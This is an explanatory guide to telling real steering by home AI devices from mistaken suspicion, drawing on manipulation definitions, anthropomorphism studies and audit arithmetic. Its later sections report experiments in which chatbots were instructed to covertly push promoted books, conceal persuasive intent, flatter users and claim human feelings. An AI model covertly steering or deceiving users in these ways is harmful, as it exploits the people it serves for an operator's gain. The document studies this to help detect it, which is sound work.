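# How to tell whether a home AI device is steering people or only seems to be

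## Steering, manipulation and mistaken attribution of intent

Home AI is software that senses, decides or converses inside a household device, such as a smart speaker, television, thermostat or refrigerator. These devices recommend programmes, set temperatures, reorder groceries and carry advertisements, and the people who live with them sometimes suspect that a device is trying to influence what they do. Some of these suspicions are mistaken, and real influence sometimes goes unnoticed by everyone in the house. Telling real influence from mistaken suspicion requires evidence, as well as definitions that separate what happened from the effect it had and from what anyone intended.

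Suppose a family talks over dinner about replacing the coffee machine, and someone mentions a brand. The next morning one of them asks the kitchen speaker how to descale the old machine, and the answer names the same brand. By the weekend the family has bought a machine of that brand. They believe the speaker listened in at dinner and pushed the brand on them.

The family's complaint combines three questions: whether the device did something, such as recording the dinner conversation and using it; whether that changed anyone's behaviour; and whether anyone, or anything, intended the change. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others. The speaker may have given the same answer to everyone in the country who asked about descaling that week. The family may have already decided at dinner, in which case the answer changed nothing, even if the manufacturer had paid for it. Or the answer may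 have changed their decision, but mentioned the brand only because its manual is the best-known text on descaling.

### Terms

A system steers people when it causes them to choose or act differently from how they would have without it, whether or not anyone intended it. A purchase that follows a recommendation counts as steering only if the buyer would otherwise have bought something else, or nothing. A single event cannot show that steering occurred, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the system. The term does not imply blame, since even a thermostat that lowers the heating at night steers a household towards thicker blankets.

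Manipulation is steering that serves an aim of the system or its operator and works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The operator is whoever can set what the device does, and may be neither its maker nor its owner. For example, the advertising trade publication PPC Land reports that Amazon has extended an advertising format on its assistant Alexa+ to other makers' hardware, including Bose speakers. A complaint to Bose about such an advertisement may therefore go to the wrong company.

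A dark pattern is a design that benefits its owner by leading users into choices they would not otherwise make. This definition is close to the wording of *Dark Patterns* (2020), by Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues. *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces* (2022), by Owens, Gunawan and colleagues, applies much the same idea to voice devices. Definitions vary a good deal, though. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compared 19 from research papers, regulators and legislation. Eight require that the designer intended the effect, four require a benefit to the service and four require harm to users. Benefit is the most workable of these criteria for a household audit, because an outsider can usually see who gains from a design but can seldom see what the designer intended. *Understanding Dark Patterns in Home IoT Devices* (2023) audited 57 popular devices and found dark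 patterns throughout, most of all in speakers, doorbells and cameras.

Misattribution of intent is believing that a device acted with an aim towards the user when the event has another cause. A person can be right about what happened and still make this mistake about why. If the speaker's answer came from the descaling manual, and the answer led to the purchase, then the speaker did steer the family, but they were wrong to think it intended to.

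### The four axes of manipulation

Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation by an AI system. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed the definitions and found that they differ on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They were mainly concerned with systems that learn to manipulate people even though their designers don't want them to, either because the systems imitate human text that contains manipulation or because training rewarded clicks, viewing time or approval.

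A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, if a television's maker trains its recommendations to maximise viewing hours, the system is rewarded for anything that keeps the household watching, including a long series that people finish only because they have already watched half of it. A system can have this incentive without influencing people, because it may have had too little data or training to find the behaviour that is rewarded.

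Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, a definition that makes no claim about minds. A speaker might meet it by moving its offer of a music subscription to Friday evening because the household tends to accept then, and moving it again when Fridays stop working. Making the offer once, at a random moment, does not qualify. Without the intent axis, a system that stumbled on a harmful trick once while trying things out would count as a manipulator. But applying the axis requires measuring intent, and no agreed method exists. The candidate tests for both incentive and intent rely on access to the system's training or on watching how it adapts.

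The third axis, covertness, is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A row of films labelled "for you" is covert if it favours the operator's own productions and viewers think it reflects their taste. Asking viewers whether they knew is a poor test because they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question can prompt a yes.

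Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms a person who would on balance have been better off without it. A thermostat that drifts two degrees lower every evening saves the household money but leaves a grandmother cold, and no instrument can measure how much each effect should count. Some influence that looks manipulative also does good. For example, making organ donation the default on a form raises registrations, largely through inertia. If the definition of manipulation leaves out harm, an auditor can establish how the thermostat influenced people before anyone argues about whether they were better off.

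### Whether manipulation must be hidden

The main dispute is over whether manipulation must be covert. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers, whereas persuasion and coercion happen in the open. Carroll and colleagues lean towards the same view, arguing that a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. Recent definitions often include covertness too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to influence without the person's full awareness or understanding.

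Some ordinary cases count against this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the examples of nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to miss and which people commonly call manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the "roach motel", a service so tiresome to cancel that customers stay, fully aware of what is keeping them. A home version would be a television that asks every evening for permission to track viewing, with no button for "never", until the viewer gives in. The viewer could have kept refusing, so this isn't coercion, at least if coercion means leaving someone only one acceptable option, which is the account that Carroll and colleagues cite.

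Susser and colleagues reply that open guilting or temptation is usually a failed attempt at covert influence, because people who know of an influence can take it into account when they decide. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, doubts that knowing is enough. He imagines a marketing expert, Zaire, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and does her best to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. A defender of the hidden-influence view could answer that Zaire does not perceive how the advertisements affect her feelings, so the example alone may do little to settle the dispute.

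Klenk also argues, without relying on examples, that if manipulation is hidden by definition, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. Whether a car salesman manipulated a buyer would then depend on what the buyer noticed instead of what the salesman did. In a household audit, if a family saw through a device's tactic, gave in anyway and complained on the spot, their complaint would perversely show that they had not been manipulated. That is reason enough to measure covertness without making it a requirement for manipulation.

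If it is dropped, another criterion has to replace it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. Klenk thinks criteria of this kind miss peer pressure and wrongly include everyday trust in what others say. He defines manipulation by indifference instead, as influence that aims to be effective but whose means are not chosen in order to show people their reasons. This definition usefully covers automated systems that have no intention to trick anyone. It also covers much ordinary advertising, which troubles Klenk less than it might because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

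If manipulation is defined by deception and bypassed judgement, the television's nightly prompt is a borderline case. It deceives nobody, and it wears down viewers' judgement more than it bypasses it. The prompt is still a dark pattern if it benefits the operator and gets viewers to give consent they would otherwise withhold, and it is steering once any viewer gives in. An auditor can establish both without deciding whether to call the prompt manipulation.

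### The four outcomes of a report

Set intent aside for a moment. Either a device steered someone or it did not, and either that person reports steering or does not.

| | The person reports steering | The person reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The device steered them | Correct report | Miss |
| The device did not steer them | False alarm | Correct silence |

A false alarm is a report of steering that did not happen, and a miss is steering that the affected person does not report. Auditors who rely on complaints see only the reported cases, so even if they judge every complaint correctly, they learn how many were false alarms but nothing about misses.

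In a hypothetical group of 100 households, a device steers 20, and 5 of those complain. Of the other 80, 10 also complain. The auditor finds that two thirds of the 15 complaints are false alarms, so the device looks unfairly accused, even though it also steered 15 households that didn't complain. Urging people to be more suspicious would lead some of those 15 to complain, but it would probably also produce more false alarms from the 80 that weren't steered.

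### What home devices can do in 2026

Conversation has made it harder to tell whether a device is steering people. Amazon (2026) said in October that its new Alexa has hundreds of millions of users, and that they talk to it two to three times more. The more people talk to an assistant, the more chances there are for a brand to come up, by design or by accident. Alexa also speaks unprompted. Amazon gives the example of a suggestion to leave early when traffic is heavy. One of the speakers Amazon released that month has a camera and can recognise a box of cereal to help its owner reorder it.

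Advertisements now appear in the same exchanges. Amazon's *Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+'s conversational entertainment content* (2026) describes a format, opened to more advertisers in April 2026, that shows sponsored entertainment when people ask aloud what to watch. Another format lets people ask questions aloud about an advertisement and buy through it, and Amazon also describes concert advertisements appearing on the screens of people who play that kind of music. A week later, someone may remember that "Alexa suggested it" but not whether the suggestion was an answer or an advertisement.

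Even a large measured difference in what people choose can leave it unclear whether a device is steering them. Rijo (2026) reported such a difference for Amazon's television software in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*. Better suggestions would produce this increase, but so would viewers no longer looking past the first result.

### Rival explanations

When a complaint arrives, an auditor has at least eight explanations to keep open.

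- Coincidence. A speaker that names dozens of brands in a month will now and then name one that the family has just discussed.
- Heightened attention after a conversation. The speaker may have been naming the coffee brand for weeks, and the family heard it only once they had a reason to.
- Malfunction. A reviewer for Consumer Reports found Alexa+ a big step forward and still ran into a "weird glitch" every now and then.
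- A forgotten setting. Alexa+ can buy a product when it falls to a price that the customer chose earlier, even in the middle of the night, as PPC Land reported. A customer who has forgotten the instruction sees a machine that shops by itself.
- Another person with access. A teenager, a guest or a former partner who still has the password may have asked the question or changed the setting. Alexa+ can recognise individual speakers, PPC Land notes, but the person complaining may not know what the others asked.
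- A disclosed feature. Samsung confirmed in September 2025 that a software update would put advertisements on some of its Family Hub refrigerators in the United States, which cost at least $1,799. Five months earlier an executive had said there were no plans for advertisements on its appliance screens, as Rogelberg (2025), in *Samsung confirms it will begin showing you advertisements*, recounts. An owner who read only the earlier statement could easily take the first advertisement for a fault or an intrusion.
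- Steering nobody designed. Klenk describes software that tests versions of a page against each other and installs the winner automatically. The winner may be a dark pattern that no person chose or even looked at.
- Steering by design. The operator wanted the change in behaviour and picked the means.

Several of these can be true at once. Knowing that a feature was disclosed rules out very little, because an advertisement that isn't secret may still change what people buy. In the coffee family's case, a daughter might have asked the speaker about coffee machines on Monday, the speaker might have used that topic in its suggestions, as the announced personalisation allows, and a manufacturer might have paid for the slot.

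## Why people see intentions in appliances

When the speaker named the brand from their dinner conversation, the coffee family thought it had listened to them and was after something. They did not think of a descaling manual. Psychologists call this habit anthropomorphism. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) defines it as attributing higher mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to things that are not human. The habit can lead people to see an aim behind an accident. It can also make them miss real steering, because people who feel at ease with a device have less reason to question it.

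### Moving shapes and the intentional stance

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed about 30 people an animation of moving shapes and asked them what was happening. Waytz reports that all but one described a human drama in which each shape had motives and feelings. Heider later argued that the motives tied together movements that would otherwise be "a chaos of juxtaposed items".

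The viewers may not have believed that a shape on a screen can be jealous. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (Seymour and Van Kleek, 2021) points out that people often treat computers as if they had human traits without really believing they do. So an auditor should be slow to take "the thermostat wants us to freeze" literally. The person who says it may believe it, or may just be complaining that the heating goes off too early.

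In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way people predict behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. They treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a thermostat "believes" the room is at 17 degrees and "wants" it at 20, so it will turn on the boiler. The prediction is correct, but it doesn't show whether the thermostat has an inner life.

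Dennett's stance fits too many cases to settle the question for an auditor. Suppose the auditor assumes that the kitchen speaker knows the family needs a coffee machine and wants to sell them one. The auditor would then predict that it will name a brand, and it did. But the speaker would also name that brand if its answer came from the best-known manual on descaling, so the successful prediction does not favour the sales motive. Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent partly resembles Dennett's stance, and an auditor who uses it has to look for behaviour that would distinguish the two explanations, such as the shifting Friday offer.

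### When people see a mind in a machine

People anthropomorphise only some things, and only some of the time. *On seeing human* (2007), by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, explains this variation with three factors, one concerning what people know and two concerning what they need.

The factor concerning knowledge is called "elicited agent knowledge". People know far more about being human than about being a refrigerator, so when an unfamiliar thing reminds them of humans, they use what they know about humans to understand it. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a humanlike shape, gestures and a voice all have this effect. A speaker that answers in sentences is therefore much more likely to remind people of humans than a refrigerator that hums.

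People also need to understand and predict what is around them, which psychologists call effectance motivation. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a driver who thinks nothing of a car until it fails to start, then gets angry at it as though it had a mind. In 1757, David Hume similarly traced belief in invisible powers to ignorance of causes combined with anxiety about the future. Distraction seems to matter too. Waytz cites experiments in which adults accepted purposeful explanations of natural events more readily while their minds were busy with something else. People who talk to a kitchen speaker while cooking are usually distracted in the same way.

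The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the need for company. Lonelier people attributed more human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner, according to the Chicago Booth article.

On this theory, false alarms should be most common among people who live alone with a talking device that has begun to behave oddly. But discounting their complaints would be a mistake, because real steering can also make a device behave oddly. This can happen, for example, when a software update introduces advertisements.

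### Experiments with unpredictable gadgets

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from five studies that Waytz and colleagues published in 2010. In one, people who reported more frequent computer malfunctions also saw more of a mind in their computers. This result alone could mean that people who see minds in computers remember the malfunctions better.

Three further studies varied how predictably gadgets and robots behaved, and in all three, participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in brain regions that people use when thinking about other minds. In the remaining study, everyone watched videos of a robot, but the experimenters paid a randomly chosen group to predict what it would do. The paid group rated the robot as more humanlike. Since payment was the difference between the groups, the result suggests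 that the need to predict the robot's behaviour, and not just something strange in its movements, led people to see it as more humanlike.

Lack of control has a similar effect. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson (2003), which Waytz also describes, some participants used an electromagnet to move a set of marbles and others only watched. Those who only watched described the marbles as having intentions significantly more often than those with the magnet, who rarely did. In the home, the person who set the thermostat's schedule is like the participants with the magnet, while the rest of the household just sees the temperature change.

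People are also more likely to see intentions behind bad outcomes. In Morewedge (2009), people played games for money against an unknown partner, and those who lost money or got an unfair split were more likely to think the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. Nearly all complaints to an auditor are about unwelcome events, so they come from the situations in which people are most likely to see intent.

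People also find it satisfying to explain things by intentions. Waytz and his colleagues showed people short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, and told them to describe two of these in human terms and the other two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had described in human terms. Waytz acknowledges that whether they actually were is an open question. A complainant who says "I know exactly what it's doing" may be reporting this feeling, so their confidence should count for little until a test of the device supports the claim.

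These experiments measured whether people saw a mind in a gadget, not whether they suspected it of pushing a brand of coffee machine. Research on "phantom costs", the hidden risks and motives that people suspect behind an unreasonably generous offer, comes closer to that suspicion. *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, set out to explain earlier findings that people suspect such motives in robots too, though less than in humans. The suspicion depends on the offer lacking a sufficient explanation. A television that suddenly gives away six months of a film channel might therefore arouse more suspicion than one that charges for it, whatever its operator intends.

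### The belief that devices listen

Many people share the coffee family's suspicion. For *My phone must be listening!* (2025), Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues surveyed 886 people in spring 2023, 300 in the United States, 293 in the Netherlands and 293 in Poland. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, several explanations for advertisements that match something a person has recently talked about offline. In the United States, 72% thought it at least somewhat likely that a device had listened to the conversation, compared with 55.8% in the Netherlands and 57.1% in Poland. The statement they rated referred to "my phone or another device", so the numbers don't isolate smart speakers.

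People can hold this belief without anthropomorphizing the device. Someone who thinks that Amazon records dinner conversations to sell advertisements may be wrong about the recording, but they are attributing the aim to a company, and companies do have aims. The survey did not test whether devices listen. Segijn and colleagues note that eavesdropping is technically possible and that companies deny doing it for commercial purposes, though one American media company advertised a service called "Active Listening".

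The survey shows who believes that devices are listening, and in what circumstances. The table gives each factor's correlation with this belief, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Factor | United States | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy mentality | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| How often it happened to the respondent | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| How often the respondent heard of it happening to others | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
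| Longer delay between conversation and advertisement | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Self-rated technical skill (not significant) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, has the largest correlation in the table, at 0.38 in the United States. Squaring this figure shows that the trait accounts for about 14% of the variation in belief there. The scale includes statements that organisations closely monitor all citizens and usually hide the true motives for their decisions. A person who has read a few privacy policies might agree with both. Because these statements resemble the belief in listening, some of the correlation may come from the overlap.

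People believed more strongly that devices were listening when matching advertisements came often and soon after a conversation. One would expect this pattern if a device were listening, but chance matches are also easier to notice while the conversation is fresh in memory. Segijn and colleagues warn that the belief may also affect how many matches people report, because those who already believe in listening may be quicker to count an advertisement as a match.

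Technical skill made no significant difference in any of the three countries. This is a little surprising, since *Seeing Minds in Others* reports that people tend to explain a machine's behaviour by intentions when they are uncertain and lack a better explanation, for instance because they know little about computers. The two findings may be compatible, because Segijn and colleagues measured how skilled people said they were, with statements such as that they find any device easy to use, and a person can be comfortable with gadgets without knowing how advertisers choose whom to target. Either way, an auditor has no reason here to find a complaint more or less credible because of the complainant's technical skill.

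Comparing two of the survey's questions is perhaps more useful to an auditor than any of the correlations. Before showing respondents any explanations, Segijn and colleagues asked them to explain such advertisements in their own words. Of the Americans who had experienced one, 47.2% mentioned listening, and only 2.1% mentioned that the conversation might have made the advertisement more noticeable. When the same group later read this second explanation, they rated it 5.03 out of 7 on average, about level with listening at 4.97. Most of them had not thought of it themselves, but they had no particular objection to it. Someone whose complaint mentions only listening may therefore be willing to accept another explanation.

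### When a humanlike device lowers suspicion

Anthropomorphism, described so far as a source of suspicion, may also reduce suspicion of voice assistants. *Can the humanisation of smart home speakers improve users' attitude* surveyed 679 American owners of smart speakers, about two thirds of whom used Alexa. Owners who saw their speaker as more human felt less watched by it and took a more favourable view of covert information collection, meaning collection without a request for permission at the time. The survey did not establish whether any speaker was collecting information covertly, but if one were, these answers suggest that the owners who humanised it most would be among the least likely to object.

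Trust shows a similar pattern, with some complications. Seymour and Van Kleek surveyed 500 British owners of voice assistants and analysed the Alexa users separately. Those who saw Alexa as more human tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.31) and feel closer to it (0.40). Among users of Google's assistant, the link with trust was weaker (0.20) and not statistically significant. Trust in Alexa was more closely related to trust in Amazon (0.48) than to seeing the assistant as human, so Amazon's reputation may explain some of the trust that seems to come from a friendly voice.

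Both of these surveys measured people as they were, so neither can show that making a speaker more human makes people less wary. *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* (Voorveld and Araujo, 2020) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing this. The researchers asked 180 people to imagine that they were cooking for eight friends and had asked a virtual assistant which chocolate to buy for a dessert, and the assistant recommended a fictional brand. The assistant was called Charlie for some participants and had no name for others, and its recommendation came from a smart speaker, from a voice on a phone or as text on a phone screen.

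Participants who dealt with the assistant named Charlie worried less that it would influence their decisions and freedom of choice than those who dealt with the nameless version, averaging 3.48 against 4.02 on a seven-point scale. They also liked the recommended brand slightly more (4.44 against 4.11). They were no less aware that the recommendation might be advertising; their average was slightly higher (5.47 against 5.19), but the difference was not statistically significant. The name seems to have made people less worried about influence without hiding it from them, which is relevant to the dispute over whether manipulation has to be covert.

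The smart speaker did not have the same effect. People who heard the recommendation from a speaker were the most concerned about security, at 5.14 against 4.37 for a voice on a phone. They were also less inclined to follow it than people who read it on a screen, at 3.97 against 4.63. A voice therefore doesn't always make people less wary. However, the participants were only imagining a purchase, with a device that many of them may not have owned, and years of everyday use could change how they react.

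Other research finds that humanlike assistants can be threatening. Lavado-Nalvaiz and colleagues (2022), as discussed in the survey of 679 owners, found that people perceived lower privacy risks when an assistant was modestly humanlike and higher risks when it was very humanlike. This fits the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 idea that people warm to a machine as it becomes more humanlike, up to a point, and then find it creepy. The survey's hypothesis was that trust would rise and then fall in the same way, but trust fell slightly at low levels of humanness and rose by a larger amount at higher ones.

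Part of the disagreement probably comes from studies measuring different things. Feeling watched, trusting a company with data, perceiving a risk and liking a brand are separate reactions, and one person can have several at once. Someone may rely on Alexa for recipes and reminders but find it unsettling that the machine seems to have a mind and keep track of the household. The studies also differ in which devices they used and how humanlike those devices were. An auditor can't assume that a more humanlike assistant will draw either more or fewer complaints. But where a product's humanness lowers suspicion, a small number of complaints is poor evidence of how much it steers people.

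### Questionnaires an auditor can use

Psychologists and advertising researchers have measures for several of these reactions. Some measures describe the person, some the person's opinion of a particular message, and others the person's understanding of persuasion.

The best-known measure of the general tendency to anthropomorphise is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley introduced in *Who Sees Human?* (2010). The HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists its 15 questions, which include how far a television set experiences emotions and how far the average computer has a mind of its own. Respondents answer each question from 0 to 10, for a total between 0 and 150 (*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*).

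A high total can mislead, because only five of the questions are about technology. Five are about animals and five about things like mountains, trees and the wind. A person who is sure that fish, cows, cheetahs, insects and reptiles have minds could score 50 without attributing any mental trait to an appliance. For a complaint about a television, the relevant answers are those about technology. Researchers can also add 15 control questions about traits that aren't mental, such as how lethargic the average camera is, to help identify people who give high ratings to everything. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* used both sets and found that the main questions were reasonably consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.80 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.58 for the controls.

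The questions are also rather philosophical. Many adults who swear at their car in traffic will still say it has no free will. *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale* notes criticism that such abstract wording may explain why adults report so little anthropomorphism. The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire uses more everyday examples. One of its statements, quoted in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, is about feeling that one's computer, printer or smartphone "is being deliberately awkward". Another is about wondering whether a computer runs slowly on purpose after its owner has shouted at it. An auditor who wants to know when people wrongly see intent in a device would probably learn more from these statements than from abstract questions about cars or the ocean.

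In the 1990s, the marketing researcher Margaret Campbell developed a scale for inferred manipulative intent. It measures how far people conclude that an advertiser is trying to persuade them by unfair or inappropriate means. Unlike the IDAQ, it concerns a particular message, so an auditor could adapt it to a spoken recommendation or a sponsored tile on a television. The answers would show how unfair the message seemed to the people who received it, but not what the operator intended.

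The persuasion knowledge model is a theory of how people use what they have learned about persuasion to recognise and cope with new attempts. Voorveld and Araujo point out that people have had less practice with voice assistants than with screens, and may therefore be slower to recognise a spoken recommendation as an advertisement. The model has no single questionnaire. Voorveld and Araujo measured recognition with four statements, including that the recommendation felt like an advertisement and that the brand had paid for it. The average score was 5.32 out of 7. They had invented the brand, so people who agreed that it had paid could not have known of a real payment. High persuasion knowledge on this measure means that people suspect a commercial purpose, rightly or wrongly.

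### Why a high score does not make a complaint false

It is tempting to give a complainant the IDAQ, find a score of 120 and close the file. The arithmetic of complaints shows what is wrong with this. Let *s* be the share of households that a device steers, *r* the rate at which steered households complain and *f* the rate at which the others complain. The share of complaints that are correct is then

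*sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

In the earlier example of 100 households, *s* is 20/100, *r* is 5/20 and *f* is 10/80, so one complaint in three is correct. If people with high scores complain twice as often, whether or not the device has steered them, *r* and *f* both double and one complaint in three is still correct. If only their false alarms double, the share of correct complaints falls to one in five. It reaches zero only if high scorers never report real steering, which there is no reason to believe.

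A high score can therefore make a complaint less credible, but only if it is linked to a greater increase in false alarms than in correct reports. Testing this requires households where the truth is already known, as in experiments with planted steering. A correlation between a trait and a belief, such as the one between conspiracy mentality and the belief that devices listen, cannot settle this, because Segijn and colleagues did not know which of their respondents were right.

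Another difficulty is that complainants normally fill in a questionnaire after the event, which may have affected their answers. If unpredictable gadgets lead people to see more mind in them, a device that really does steer a household erratically could raise its owner's score on the technology questions. The auditor would then be counting an effect of the steering against the person who reported it. The problem is worse with inferred manipulative intent, because a complainant who accuses a speaker of manipulation will naturally score high on a scale that asks about manipulation, so the score adds no independent evidence for or against the accusation.

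A low score on these questionnaires doesn't make someone a reliable witness either. A person who never sees minds in machines may also never wonder why the same brand keeps coming up. *Who Sees Human?* found that IDAQ scores predict both how much responsibility people place on an agent and how much they trust it, so a person with a high score may trust a device rather than blame it. The questionnaires are more useful when everyone in a group of households answers them, including people who have not complained, and preferably before a new feature arrives. An auditor can then see whether complaints come mainly from people who already saw minds in their appliances, and whether there are others who like their speaker and have reported nothing, but whose devices still need testing.

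## How often people miss steering that is real

Nobody can count missed steering in ordinary homes, because the people who missed it don't report it and usually nobody else knows it was there. Researchers instead set up an assistant to push certain products or choices, let people use it, and then ask what they noticed. The answers help to estimate *r*, the rate at which steered people report steering, but are much less useful for estimating *f*, the rate at which people who aren't being steered complain of it.

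### Promoted books in a shopping chat

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The readers believed they would receive the book they chose. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as promoted. Because the marking was random, promoted books suited readers no better on average than the others, so if readers chose them more than a fifth of the time, the promotion must be the reason. Afterwards the participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

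One group used an ordinary search page that listed promoted books first. The other four groups talked to an AI assistant. For one of these, the assistant showed promoted books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to take the promoted books. They also warned one of these three groups beforehand and labeled each promoted book "Sponsored". For another, they told the assistant to hide its intent.

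| Condition | Chose a promoted book | Noticed any bias | Share of the books they named that really were promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, promoted books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chat, promoted books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

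People choosing at random would have taken a promoted book 20% of the time, and people using the search page did not choose one significantly more often. When the AI assistant actively persuaded people, they chose promoted books nearly three times as often as with the search page, yet fewer than one in four noticed any bias. When the assistant concealed its persuasion, it had less influence, but people still chose promoted books far more often than with the search page and noticed bias hardly more often. The results were much the same for all five AI models tested.

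The warning and labels lowered the share of promoted choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error also allows for a reduction of about 15 points, so labels may do some good. Yet 60% of this group reported no bias, although the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote certain books and had labelled those books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

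The question may also have misled them. Someone who knows that a book is an advertisement can honestly answer that the assistant wasn't biased. Similarly, a television viewer may not think of a sponsored tile as an attempt to influence anyone. An auditor who asks only "did it try to steer you?" will count these people as having noticed nothing. Asking separately whether they saw any advertising would be safer.

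### How many of the steered people missed it

The 77.7% of people who reported no bias did not all miss the persuasion, because many of them were not steered. Some would have picked the promoted book anyway, and others ignored the assistant's advice. The experiment shows how many choices changed, but not which people changed theirs.

The share of people who noticed bias sets a minimum for how many steered people missed it. When the assistant tried to persuade people, 61.2% chose a promoted book, against 26.8% when the same kind of assistant stayed neutral, so the persuasion changed at least 34 choices in every 100. About 22 people in 100 noticed bias. Even if all 22 were among the steered, another 12 steered people, roughly a third of the 34, missed it. If none of the 22 were, all 34 missed it. For concealed persuasion, the same calculation gives no minimum, because about 14 people in 100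 changed their choice and about 15 noticed something. Everyone who was steered could have noticed, though that would be surprising.

An earlier experiment gives a closer estimate. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the United Kingdom spent ten minutes asking an assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, then chose which they would buy. The assistant secretly favoured one novel for some participants and the other for the rest. For about 36% of participants, the choice depended on which novel the assistant favoured.

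When asked, 61% said the assistant had tried to influence them and 39% said it hadn't. It changed choices in both groups, if anything more among those who said it hadn't tried. So around four in ten or slightly more of the people whose choice it changed had not noticed.

Werner and colleagues told these participants that the bot acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, offered them £2 for correct answers about the steering, and gave them only two products to watch. Few of the participants who answered yes can have been guessing, because 96.3% of them also named the right novel, and guessers would have been wrong half the time. A substantial share of participants therefore missed the steering despite the warning and the offer of money.

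### Noticing and resisting are separate

People who notice steering may still go along with it. In the Murakami experiment, participants who correctly identified the favoured novel were still more likely to choose it. Klenk's Zaire likewise understood the advertisements aimed at her and still began to waver. So if someone says "I could tell it was pushing that brand", that isn't evidence that the push failed.

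The reverse also happens. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, gave 150 people two tasks to do with a chatbot, planning a week in Paris and researching a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained planted dark patterns of five kinds:

- empty flattery;
- a slanted comparison of brands;
- claims to human memories or feelings;
- topics slipped in that the user had not asked for;
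- harmful advice.

Participants could click a flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern. Of the 150, 120 flagged none of the planted messages.

Some participants also had a cartoon dog beside the chat, which barked and showed a short warning when separate software detected a dark pattern. Those who could dismiss the warning followed the chatbot's slanted suggestions 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for those with no help. They flagged 4.3% of the planted messages, about the same as the 3.7% in the group without help, and they did not report more awareness of dark patterns afterwards. In the Paris task, half of the group without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and rated lower than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible warning.

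Other kinds of help appeared to do less, though with 30 people per group the study could have missed some effects. Compliance was 63.0% when people had to write a reply to the warning before continuing. It was about 60% when they were briefed about dark patterns beforehand, and those people flagged roughly 10% of the planted messages. Neither result differed significantly from the group without help.

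People often accept suggestions for good reasons, so the 71.7% is not a rate of steering. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice after a single conversation. The 18-point drop is better evidence because the warnings were assigned at random. But the published results cover only the choices that followed planted messages, so the dog may have made people better at resisting manipulation or just less willing to take any advice from the chatbot.

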